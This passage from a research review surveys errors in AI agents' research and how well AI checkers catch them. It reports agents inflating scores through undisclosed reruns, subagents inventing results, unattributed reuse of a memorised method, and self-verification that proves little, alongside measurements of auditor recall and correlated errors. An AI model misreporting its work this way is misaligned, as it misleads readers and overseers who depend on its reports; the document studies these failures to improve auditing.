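The low scores for the paper alone are partly due to how the team built the test. Leakage and misuse of metrics were rare in the agents' real output, so the team planted them by hand. To add leakage, it changed the code and adjusted the logs to match, which may have left nothing in the paper for an auditor to find. This is realistic because the civil war papers also contained no visible sign of their leakage. But a planted flaw may be easier to spot in the code than one that arises naturally, so the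 80% could be too high.

Luo and colleagues recommend that conferences and journals require logs and code with any research that an agent carries out. An agent can keep these records automatically. Human researchers rarely have a complete account of the experiments they tried and dropped, so agents' work could be easier to audit than human work if developers release the logs.

### Inflated results in the search for a new method

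More capable models can still report their work misleadingly. The research group Epoch AI asked two agents to invent a training method that would beat a strong baseline (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). It compared their results with a method from a recent paper by human researchers, which the agents' underlying models had never seen. Each agent had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access.

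Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found nothing that improved performance. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but its method slowed training considerably. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method.

Both agents, Fable 5 and Sol, inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better one. The transcripts show that both recognised the effect. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups also described the new mechanisms in detail without making clear that these mechanisms did little or relied on earlier work.

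Owen and Bye can't tell whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Readers would get the wrong impression whatever the motive. Searching for bugs would not have helped much, because the code could have worked as the agent designed it to.

Human researchers do something similar. Some of the recommender-system researchers, for example, used test scores to choose when to stop training. They left no transcript of their reasoning, so nobody knows how many realised this would inflate their results.

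The Epoch AI study covers one task and a few models, so it can't show how often agents' reports are misleading. Its results also suggest that models with more knowledge can still produce misleading reports. GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model that had probably memorised the human paper, got the highest score by reimplementing part of that paper's method and did not mention the source.

### Two papers that the original authors rejected

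Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data behind a model's predictions. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run its language model, a separate budget for experiments and full access to the web. Researchers who had written the two papers then graded the results, acting as conference reviewers.

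The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done nearly all of the engineering by themselves, including hundreds of experiments, but they had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and given up on the best ideas too early. In the second project, the agent concluded from several failed attempts at a detector that no detector of this kind could work, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". The conclusion of such a paper would not follow from its results even if every number were correct.

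Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a result look better. Instead, the agents tended to start with ambitious claims and drop them when the evidence went against them. In the persona project, an AI reviewer demanded stronger experiments. The agent then gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned its main claim. Many of the human researchers in the recommender-system audit had skipped this kind of comparison.

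The main agent could also hand tasks to subagents, which are separate runs of a model with their own instructions. The team knows of five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check the subagents' work, caught all five. The team may have missed others, and the study does not report how many silent bugs remained in the code.

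The choice of model does not fully explain the contrast with the Epoch AI study. The two agents run by Kirgis and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, but the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding. In the Epoch AI study, the same model left its reruns out of its write-up. This may be because Epoch AI asked for a method that beat a baseline, while Kirgis and colleagues wanted a good paper, which could report a failure. With so few runs, this is only a guess.

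The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, and they disclose this. The low grades are probably still right, because the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance either.

### Errors that people also make

The cases fall into four groups, each with a counterpart in human research:

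| Kind of error | Example from an agent | Similar human example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | Coding errors that stopped five of 12 experiments | The padding bugs in speech software |
| Methodology error | Choosing attempts by their test scores | Choosing when to stop training by the test score |
| Exploiting a faulty score | Programs that avoided the correctness check | Scoring the easy pixels outside the retina |
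| False or inflated reporting | Invented numbers and undisclosed reruns | Selective reporting |

AI agents' bugs and methodology errors look much like human ones, as expected of models trained on human code and papers. Some errors are both questionable choices and paper-code mismatches, such as when an agent replaces a dataset to save time and then describes the original one in the paper. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) lists "implementation drift under execution pressure" among six recurring failures in four attempts to generate machine learning papers. Three of the attempts failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth produced a paper that was accepted by a venue for AI-written research.

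Agents probably exploit scoring code more often than people do, because many agents work by trying to raise a score automatically. They may also invent results more often, because a language model can produce a plausible number without running anything, while a person who makes up a number normally knows it and risks their career. The five cases among the subagents suggest that this still happened in 2026. Both comparisons are judgements from a handful of cases, since none of the studies measured how often people make the same errors.

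### Reasons to expect fewer errors

The earlier estimate of how often a wrong number overturns a paper's conclusion, used in the calculation at the start of this reference, may apply reasonably well to agents as well as people, since it depends mainly on what the paper claims and how large the error is. The estimated share of papers with a bug is much less certain for agents, because they write and test code differently than people do.

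Agents can repeat experiments more often than most people would. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible, in which each agent's solution ran 200 times for scoring. Averaging 200 independent runs cuts the random error to about a fourteenth of a single run's. In a similar contest with a small language model, a baseline that a public leaderboard had accepted at 3,250 training steps needed 3,290 to pass a stricter check by the company Prime Intellect.

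Tests and independent checks are more useful than reruns for catching bugs, and agents can also produce them with little effort. The agents in the Kirgis study wrote a script to reproduce all their results. One also spot-checked the statistics behind a surprising reversal and found an error before it reached the paper.

Agents have become much better at fixing bugs that stop a program, and fewer of their experiments have failed since The AI Scientist. This decline is weaker evidence that their results are correct than it appears, because an agent could write far fewer programs that crash without writing fewer that run normally but give wrong results.

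### Reasons to expect more errors

An agent that tries many variants and keeps the best score also selects for bugs that raise the score. Suppose each attempt independently has a probability b of containing a bug that lifts its score above anything an honest improvement could achieve. If the researcher makes n attempts and reports the highest score, then

chance that the reported result comes from a bug = 1 − (1 − b)^n

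If b, the chance that a bug inflates a given variant's score, is 2%, a person who tries five variants has a 10% chance of reporting a false result. An agent that tries 100 has an 87% chance, even if its code is just as reliable. Bugs that lower a score tend not to affect the reported result, because the agent discards those attempts. The real risk will be lower if the agent investigates suspiciously good scores, and higher if it makes more attempts.

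Agents can also lose track of a long project. Agents in the Kirgis study acknowledged rules about exploration time early on but later ignored them. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this partly to how the software condenses earlier work when it no longer fits in the model's working memory. Trehan and Chopra list loss of memory and context as a recurring failure. An agent that forgets why it set certain data aside could easily write a new program that trains on that data.

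Even if agents had the same error rate as people, they could produce many more wrong papers. Beel and colleagues estimated that a paper from The AI Scientist cost $6 to $15 and took 3.5 hours of human work. At that pace, one person could produce ten papers in a 35-hour week. By comparison, Benjamin and Lawrence each spent 8 to 10 hours, with AI help, checking a single paper on model sizes. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can also submit many AI-generated papers for review and disclose only the acceptances, which would make the problem worse.

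### The missing comparison

To compare the error rates of people and agents directly, researchers would need to give both the same questions and have auditors inspect the code without knowing who wrote it. None of the studies above did this. Kirgis and colleagues had human and agent papers on the same questions, but their reviewers graded only the agents' papers, knew that agents had written them, and did not count bugs.

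In the *ReproBridge* reruns, 8% of the outcomes that agents obtained from original code were invalid, which is the closest thing to an error rate for agents. The figure covers only agents, and they were reproducing known results. An agent doing new research has no published number to compare with its own, so some of its errors would be harder to notice.

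## How well AI checkers find errors in papers and code

AI agents can write papers faster than people can check them, so other AI systems will probably do much of the checking. In tests published in 2026, the best AI checkers found roughly 60% to 80% of the errors that researchers planted in papers. Hardly any of these tests involved research code, so they are weak evidence of how many bugs a checker would catch.

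### Where the test errors come from

To measure recall, researchers need known errors, and each way of getting them favours some kinds over others:

| Source of errors | Main advantage | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Retractions and corrections | The errors are real and often serious | Errors that a reader noticed and the authors admitted |
| Errors planted in sound papers | The list of planted errors is complete | Small, clear-cut changes to the text |
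| Mismatches reported by users | The errors are real and involve code | Mismatches that outsiders can see |
| Errors that experts found earlier | People can take the same test | Errors that experts are good at finding |

Tests with planted errors can overstate how well a checker works. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), which presents a program for checking manuscripts, is an extreme example. The program found 67 of 68 fake citations and broken cross-references planted in real papers. But when a Claude model judged 379 of the program's flags on real papers, it confirmed only 14% and rejected 60%. Most of the false flags came from a crude search for the titles of cited works, which the test with planted errors had not covered.

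### Errors that authors admitted

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a test built from 83 papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The researchers searched withdrawal notices for preprints and comments on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers, and kept only errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. They dropped any error that a reader could confirm only with the code or outside data, so SPOT doesn't measure how well a checker finds software bugs. Of the 91 errors, 37 are in equations or proofs and 27 are duplicated images.

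Son and colleagues tested ten models. The best was o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. That precision is probably too low, because the team counted every flag that didn't match a recorded error as false. A checker that found a paper's one recorded error and nine other real mistakes would have a precision of only 10%. Son and colleagues think the models were very unlikely to have found real errors beyond the recorded ones, but Bianchi's team later confirmed hundreds of mistakes in a sample of published AI papers.

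Recall varied widely by type of error. Over four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that is weaker at mathematics, found 44.4% of the duplicated images.

Newer models do much better on the mathematical errors. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and their own Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which uses the same model many times, on the 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini found 16 (55.2%) in a single reading, and PAT found 26 (89.7%). In one paper, Gemini accepted a false claim about a type of abstract space in its single reading, while PAT built a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

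Jayaram and colleagues list these results beside SPOT's original 21.1%, but that figure covers every type of error, including errors in images. They also replaced SPOT's strict grading with one that accepts any logically equivalent description of the error. A fairer comparison is o3's 62.6%, although o3 had four attempts and a slightly larger set of errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro may also have seen some of the withdrawal notices in its training data. Jayaram and colleagues do not report precision.

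### Errors planted in papers

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had AI models rewrite passages of papers from ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, so that a central claim no longer held. This produced 713 faulty versions. Five models then each ranked the passages most likely to contain the error. GPT-5 did best, with the right passage among its first three guesses for 19.2% of the papers and among its first ten for 39.1%. The other four models scored between 19.8% and 35.2% with ten guesses.

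Three tests from 2026 used newer models:

- Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted false claims, faulty reasoning, flawed experimental designs and small changes to formulas in papers from eight fields. They tested the most expensive models on 24 of the papers.
- Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, partly by deleting important information.
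- *Auditing AI peer reviewers* used 15 machine learning preprints and 15 in astrophysics, with 357 errors that ranged from subtle to blatant.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest recall of any single model in all three.

| Published | Papers | Checker | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Machine learning | GPT-5, ten guesses | 39.1% |
| June 2026 | Eight fields | GPT-5.5, one reading | 59.8% |
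| June 2026 | Eight fields | GPT-5.5, passage by passage | 71.6% |
| November 2026 | Psychology | GPT-5.5 | 71.0% |
| November 2026 | Machine learning | GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 81.1% |
| November 2026 | Astrophysics | GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% |

The tests differ in difficulty, so the rise from 39% to 81% doesn't measure progress. Xi and colleagues limited the number of guesses, and some errors in the last test were obvious, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. Comparing models on the same test is safer. On the psychology papers, GPT-5.4 found 56 or 60 errors depending on its settings, and GPT-5.5 found 66 or 71. But Claude Opus 4.8 found 52, fewer than the 59 found by the older Opus 4.6. Differences this small could be due to chance.

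GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, so current checkers may do better than the table suggests.

It's also hard to plant good errors. Litvak had to discard a first set of errors because the models found nearly all of them, and did not check all 100 final errors by hand. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 40 of their own planted errors and judged that 33 were real, two were not errors at all and five were ambiguous. A checker that correctly ignored the two non-errors would have been marked as missing them. In all three tests, an AI model also decided whether the checker had found each error.

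### Instructions, tools and access to sources

A checker's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* tested each model once with a one-sentence request for a referee report and once with a 978-line prompt that described what to check. On the machine learning papers, the long prompt raised GPT-5.5's recall from 63.9% to 81.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 11.1% to 51.1%. On astrophysics papers, it raised Gemini's recall by 25 percentage points but GPT-5.5's by less than one.

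Tools helped only when the checker used them. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.7 could also run programs and download papers through the coding agent Claude Code. With the one-sentence request, the agent read each astrophysics paper and replied without writing any programs. Its recall was 28.8%, compared with 36.7% for the same model without tools. With the long prompt, it wrote 21 multi-line programs and found 91.1% of the numerical errors and 71.4% of the mathematical errors, compared with 79.1% and 55.0% without tools. On the machine learning papers, which had fewer calculations to check, tools made no clear difference.

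Claude Code could also have downloaded the papers that the astrophysics preprints cited, but it never did, and it found 26.7% of the planted citation errors, such as misquoted results. Skepthical, a checker that the study's team developed, always reads the cited papers and found 46.7%. Requiring this step gave no advantage on the machine learning papers, perhaps because the models' training had covered that literature well enough for them to detect misquotations.

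Code and logs are more important than cited papers for finding bugs, because bugs often can't be detected from a paper's text. In an experiment by Luo and colleagues, access to code and logs raised an auditor's accuracy from about 51% to 74%.

### Reading a paper more than once

A model can miss errors in a long paper because it has limited working memory for detailed checks. PAT divides a paper into segments, gives the harder ones more computation and has a separate agent check each segment, with the whole paper for reference. Nguyen and colleagues tested a system developed in their own laboratory that goes through a paper passage by passage. It keeps a running summary of definitions and claims, so it can detect when a symbol's meaning has changed since an earlier section. The system raised GPT-5.5's recall from 59.8% to 71.6%.

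Repeating the same reading is less reliable. On SPOT, o3 found 18.4% of the errors in a single attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance of finding each error, the share that it found at least once in four attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.184)^4 = 56%

The actual figure was 37.8%, so running o3 repeatedly helped, but it kept missing many of the same errors. In Litvak's test, running the same model three times found no additional errors.

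Using several different models finds more errors than using one, because they miss different things. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, six models together found 83.3% of the planted errors, compared with 71.6% for the best single model. In Litvak's test, all the systems together found 93 of the 100 errors, compared with 71 for the best single system. But using more systems also leaves someone with more comments to read. The 11 systems Litvak lists made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates.

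### False alarms

Litvak did not check whether the comments that matched no planted error were correct. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* checked the flags raised on clean copies of its papers and found that, for most systems, fewer than 10% were clearly false. GPT-5.5 with the long prompt did slightly worse on the machine learning papers, where 9 of its 69 flags (13%) were false. Although the study calls this a false-positive rate, it is the share of flags that were false, so precision was at most 87%.

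The true precision could be lower, because the study did not count ambiguous flags as false, and AI judges made many of the decisions. Precision was also below average for mathematics. Across the leading systems, 67% of the mathematical flags on machine learning papers were false, compared with 3% of the flags for general problems such as contradictions.

People who use these tools report more false alarms than the benchmark suggests. Google offered PAT to authors preparing papers for ICML and for STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Only 65% of the ICML authors who answered a survey, and 56% of the STOC authors, thought the feedback was mostly or entirely factual, though more than 90% of each group found it helpful. Among the 733 ICML respondents, 35% said it had identified a significant theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. The authors who replied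 may have been more enthusiastic than those who didn't, but they knew their papers well and could judge the feedback better than an AI model could.

Nguyen and colleagues also put their checker online, running on the older Claude Opus 4.6. Users liked 407 comments and disliked 283. An AI judge attributed 109 of the dislikes to false alarms and 49 to trivial complaints. Users voted on only 2.5% of the comments, so the votes do not measure the whole system's precision.

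### Errors that remain hard to find

The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions. From one paper, Litvak deleted the details of the study's preregistration and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Nothing in the remaining text was wrong, but a careful reviewer would ask whether the researchers had left out unfavourable results, and no system raised this concern.

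Subtle changes are harder to spot than blatant ones. The strongest systems in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* found between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors. GPT-5.5 found only 47.3% of small changes to formulas in the test by Nguyen and colleagues, but 91.1% of the mathematical errors in the machine learning papers of the later study. The tests differed in several ways. The later study included some blatant mathematical errors and used a prompt with specific instructions for checking equations, while Nguyen's team ran the models without their reasoning mode, which lets a model work through a problem before it answers.

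AI checkers may still be weak at spotting duplicated images, but the 2026 tests concentrated on text and mathematics. Jayaram's team left the image errors out of its rerun of SPOT.

### Comparing a paper with its code

The SciCoQA test by Baumgärtner and Gurevych includes 92 real mismatches between papers and their code. Of these, 42 came from problems that users reported on GitHub and 50 from reports by people who had tried to reproduce a paper. The checker reads the paper and the code but doesn't run it.

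Gemini 3.1 Pro and the much smaller GPT-5 Mini tied for first place among 22 models, each finding 43 of the 92 mismatches. Baumgärtner and Gurevych describe the best models as precise, so the main problem was the mismatches they missed. Recall was lower for papers outside a model's training data, which is a concern for checking new research. It was also lower when the paper and code together were very long, or when the paper left out something important that the code did, a weakness similar to the missed omissions in psychology papers.

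Even the 46.7% recall may be slightly too high. Two AI models had to confirm that each reported mismatch existed, and a person decided when they disagreed. Any real mismatch that both models wrongly rejected would have been left out of the test.

SciCoQA excludes ordinary bugs, SPOT excludes errors that only the code would reveal, and the planted-error tests change the text of papers rather than their code. The share of bugs in research code that AI checkers find is therefore largely unmeasured. The closest evidence comes from narrower tests. The *ReproBridge* auditors looked for invalid reruns, and the *scicode-lint* scanner caught some kinds of data leakage much more reliably than others.

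### How many errors people find

Human reviewers also miss serious errors. Xi and colleagues cite Nihar Shah's 2022 survey of peer review, which describes controlled studies in which experts missed major errors and recommended accepting the papers. Human reviewers were not given the errors planted in the 2026 tests, so the tests can't show whether a checker with 80% recall does better than a person. The checker may well do better on errors in the text, since reviewers have little time and must also judge whether the work is new and important.

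People and AI systems also tend to notice different problems. Nguyen and colleagues compared three AI systems with the official reviews of 70 conference papers. On average, both groups commented on about 7 of the same paragraphs per paper. The AI systems commented on about 15 others, and the human reviewers raised about 9 concerns that no AI system did. People wrote only 39% of all comments but 80% of those on issues with the whole paper, such as novelty. The AI systems focused more on technical details.

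Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) directly compared how well teams found errors in code with and without AI in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at the AI Replication Games, seven events held in 2024. Some teams worked without AI, and some could use ChatGPT however they liked. The AI-led teams had to pass everything through ChatGPT and could not read the paper, code or data themselves.

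Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few results from a published social science paper, look for coding errors and propose extra checks on the findings. The organisers had already found coding errors in some of the papers but had not disclosed them. They called an error major if it could in principle affect the claim the team was testing.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
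| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Human-only teams found significantly more major errors than either of the other groups, and the teams that used ChatGPT found fewer than half as many as the human-only teams. The differences in minor errors could be due to chance, and ChatGPT made no clear difference to whether a team reproduced the results. The teams that used ChatGPT may have trusted its reading of the code too much, but the experiment did not establish why they found fewer major errors.

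The average team missed 85% of the known errors in its paper. Given the estimated differences between the groups, this implies that even the human-only teams missed roughly 78%, compared with roughly 82% for AI-assisted teams and 93% for AI-led teams. The human-only teams therefore found about 22% of the errors, which probably understates what experts can do, because the teams were working on an unfamiliar paper, had two other tasks and received no reward for finding errors. But a conference reviewer usually has even less time to check the code.

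The AI results are out of date because the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Agents have since become much better at rerunning published code. The team behind CORE-Bench, a test of this skill, declared it solved in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* after correcting some grading errors in the test. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can reproduce a large share of social science findings, and that Claude Code reproduces considerably more.

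Giving those agents the original paper slightly improved their performance, but it biased them on tasks where reproduction was impossible, presumably because they could see the numbers they were supposed to get. An auditor who wants an unbiased rerun may therefore need to hide the published results from the agent. Rerunning code is also a different skill from finding bugs in it, and there seems to have been no later round of the Games to test how many of the known errors current agents would find.

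## When a clean verdict from a checker can be trusted

A checker gives a clean verdict when it examines a paper or program and flags nothing. How far that verdict can be trusted depends on how many errors the checker misses, how much correct work it flags, and how common errors are in the work it checks. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) measured the misses and false flags of CrossAudit, a system that uses one company's AI model to check work produced by another company's model.

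Dong built CrossAudit, so these studies are not independent tests of it. An AI agent designed, ran and wrote up the studies under Dong's direction, and no person rated anything in them. But the main figures are based on hidden tests and deliberately added faults rather than an AI model's opinion, and many of them are unflattering to CrossAudit.

### How much a clean verdict lowers the risk

For scientific code, Dong used SciCode, a benchmark that divides research problems into short programming steps and tests each step against numerical answers from scientists. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, attempted each step three times. From these attempts, Dong took 150 programs that passed the tests and 81 that failed, which were counted as faulty. The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, read the task and the program but not the tests.

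In a single reading, the auditor flagged 61.7% of the faulty programs and 19.8% of the correct ones. The table applies those rates to 1,000 programs, under two assumptions about how many are faulty.

| Share faulty before checking | Verdict | Faulty programs | Correct programs | Share faulty after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Flagged | 185 | 139 | 57% |
| 30% | Cleared | 115 | 561 | 17% |
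| 10% | Flagged | 62 | 178 | 26% |
| 10% | Cleared | 38 | 722 | 5% |

This calculation is an application of Bayes' rule. If b is the base rate, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

chance that a cleared program is faulty = b(1 − r) / [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

The effect of the verdict is easier to see in odds, the number of faulty programs for each correct one:

odds after a clean verdict = odds before × (1 − r)/(1 − f)

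For this auditor, the last term is 0.383/0.802, or 0.48, so a clean verdict roughly halves the odds of a fault, whatever the base rate. The 5% in the last row is low mainly because faults were already uncommon. To reduce a 30% risk to 1%, a checker with the same false-positive rate would need a recall of about 98%.

Dong's margins of error put recall between 48% and 76% and the false positive rate between 13% and 27%. The 17% in the table would be 11% at the best ends of both ranges and 23% at the worst.

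A checker with high recall may not be useful, because it may be flagging nearly everything. In an earlier version of the experiment, the instructions opened with the whole research problem instead of the single step the program was meant to solve. Over eight readings, the auditor flagged 87.7% of the faulty programs but also 68.7% of the correct ones, sometimes because a program did not solve the whole problem.

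### Why repeated readings miss the same faults

Having the auditor read each program eight times instead of once made a clean verdict only slightly more reliable. With the better instructions, the auditor flagged 72.8% of the faulty programs at least once in eight readings, but it also flagged 36.0% of the correct ones. If 30% of all programs are faulty, about 15% of those that pass all eight readings will be faulty, compared with 17% of those that pass a single reading.

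The results were worse on general-purpose code. Dong had Claude Haiku write short Python functions and kept those that passed the tests it had been shown. Of these 1,020 programs, 110 (11%) failed a larger set of hidden tests. One reading by the auditor found 10.7% of the faulty programs. If the readings were independent, eight of them would find

1 − (1 − 0.107)^8 = 60%

Eight readings of each program caught 30.0% of the faulty programs and flagged 16.0% of a sample of the correct ones. At those rates, eight clean readings lower the chance that a program is faulty only from 11% to about 9%.

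The formula fails because faults differ in difficulty, so the auditor finds some repeatedly and nearly always misses others. Dong pooled 20 readings from three models, and 57 of the 110 faulty programs still went undetected. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of those 57, the task description did not determine the answer the hidden tests required. Some of these misses may therefore be due more to unclear tasks than to failures of the auditor, although one of the raters was the agent that ran the study.

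Models from different companies also share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Two models that are each wrong on 8% of items would both be wrong on 0.6% of items if their errors were independent, but with a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 5%.

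A standard formula converts the average correlation ρ among n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number of judges = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth only 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have done so 99.99% of the time. The experiment did not involve finding bugs, but it shows why several clean verdicts can be much weaker evidence than they seem.

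CrossAudit requires the auditor to come from a different company than the model that did the work. Dong's results don't establish that this helps. On the general-purpose code, a larger Claude model found only 4 of the 110 faulty programs in eight readings, while the OpenAI model found 33. But the Claude model also flagged only 3.3% of correct programs, because it rarely rated a problem as serious enough to block the work. When Dong counted comments of any severity, the Claude model commented on 59.1% of the faulty programs and 34.0% of the correct ones, compared with 34.5% and 19.3% for the OpenAI model. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three models from Google did.

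In Dong's research, an OpenAI model reviewed each report and could refuse to approve it. The model approved one report in the sixth round, after five refusals. When it reviewed the unchanged report again, with instructions meant to hide the earlier conclusions, it raised six substantive problems that it had not raised before. This was a single trial without a control, so it doesn't show how much hiding the conclusions contributed, but it does show that the approval did not prove the report was sound.

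### Estimating what two checkers both missed

Comparing the errors that two checkers find can give a rough estimate of how many both missed. The method comes from biology, where researchers catch some animals, mark them and release them. If most animals in a second catch already have marks, the population is probably small. Errors that both checkers find correspond to the marked animals in the second catch.

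Another of Dong's studies can be used to test the method, because the true number of faulty items is known. Dong took tables of physical measurements and added a fault to each of 140 samples. The validator, a deterministic program that checked for problems such as duplicate rows and values outside the documented range, found 92 of the faulty samples. The AI auditor found 65, including 45 that the validator had also found.

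If the two worked independently, the validator should have found the same share of all faults as it did of the auditor's. It found 45 of the auditor's 65, or 69%. If 92 is 69% of the total, then

estimated total = 92 × 65 / 45 = 133

The two checkers had found 112 faulty samples between them, so the estimate implies that they missed 21. They had really missed 28.

The estimate is this close partly by luck. In 20 of the samples, Dong had shuffled some of the values that a model would have to predict, and neither checker found any of these. The formula can't account for faults that neither checker can find, so this alone should have lowered the estimate to about 120. But the validator found all the duplicate rows and the auditor found none, while the auditor caught many unit mix-ups that the validator missed. These differences made the overlap smaller than it would have been for independent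 checkers, which raised the estimate and offset most of the shortfall.

Two similar AI models will probably find many of the same errors, so an estimate of the total based on their overlap will usually be too low. Suppose a program has 100 errors, and each checker has an 80% chance of finding any of the 50 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding any of the 50 hard ones. On average, each will find 45, with 32.5 in common. The estimated total is 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62. The checkers have found 57.5 between them, so the estimate implies that about five errors are left, when there are more than 40.

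Estimates from human inspectors have the same bias. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested several versions of the method on inspections of software requirements by professionals at NASA. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. With four or five, versions that allowed for some errors being easier to find than others were typically off by 5% to 16%. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also found underestimates and proposed correcting them with a factor based on past inspections. Adding AI models may help less than adding people did, because the models' errors are strongly correlated.

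Someone also has to confirm the flags before using the formula. A false flag from one checker adds to that checker's count but usually not to the overlap, so it inflates the estimated total.

### Tracing numbers and recalculating results

A deterministic check can be exact about what it tests but may test only something narrow. Dong turned 74 correct SciCode programs into small research reports, each with a run log and a results file, and added an error to a copy of each. In 49 copies, the log, results and report did not all agree. In the other 25, Dong put the same wrong number in all three.

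CrossAudit requires every number in a report to cite its source, and ordinary code then compares the number with that source. The table shows what this check and the AI auditor flagged.

| Items | Number-tracing check | AI auditor, four readings |
|---|---|---|
| 25 reports with consistently wrong numbers | 0 | 23 |
| 74 clean reports | 0 | 12 |

The tracing check also caught all 49 inconsistent reports. The auditor's score on those reports is not a fair comparison, because the auditor's instructions included the check's findings.

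The auditor usually caught the consistent errors by working out the answer from the code. In one case it calculated 1 where the report gave 1,000. But two of its 23 correct flags were based on wrong calculations. It also raised 12 flags on supposedly clean reports. Eight of these identified real flaws that Dong had introduced by accident, such as a false statement about where the inputs were stored, and the other four were mistaken.

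Rerunning the programs caught 70 of the 74 added errors without any model's judgement. The other four were changes to numbers so close to zero that they fell within the permitted rounding difference. But these programs were correct, and Dong had changed their output afterward. If a program itself has a bug, its log, results file and report can all contain the same wrong numbers, so neither rerunning it nor number tracing will catch the bug.

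Dong's research also had a bug of this kind. In an experiment on unclear task descriptions, the software showed the auditor the wrong program in 384 readings. The automated checks correctly confirmed that the program was the same under every condition, but it was the wrong program in all of them. The AI agent running the study found the bug by noticing that a program on a rating sheet gave the answer that its hidden tests had supposedly rejected.

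AI agents sometimes misreport their own work, so an agent's claim to have verified a result is not evidence that the result is right. In a log excerpt from *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, an agent declares all the pages of its report consistent. The benchmark labels this step "lenient self-verification". The agent later checks 19 numbers in the report against its own log files and finds that they all match, but the experiment that produced the logs could still be flawed.

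*RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, gives its auditor stricter instructions. The auditor must decide which metric and settings matter before looking at the agent's numbers, so that it doesn't just accept the best number. It then opens each cited file, finds the command that produced the number, and looks for signs that the command ran, such as a plausible running time. It also checks which answers the agent was scored against and whether the number of predictions fits the test set. If the predictions are saved, it recalculates the score, which the instructions call "the strongest evidence in either direction".

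### Metric checks and experiment logs in peer review

Hicsonmez and colleagues want conferences to include similar checks in ordinary reviewing. Authors would submit their experiment logs, predictions and scoring code, ideally with the predictions and code in an online notebook that runs without installation. The conference would then publish a rating of how well this material agreed with the paper.

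In the team's trial, which covered only two scripts, the score check took at most about an hour, a short time compared with repeating the training. The team recommends starting with the logs, which authors usually already have, and adding the score check later.

Running a paper's scoring script would repeat any bug in it, so the reviewer also has to read the script or write a new one. In the model-size study, for example, a new script would have given some small models negative averages where Li's code gave zero.

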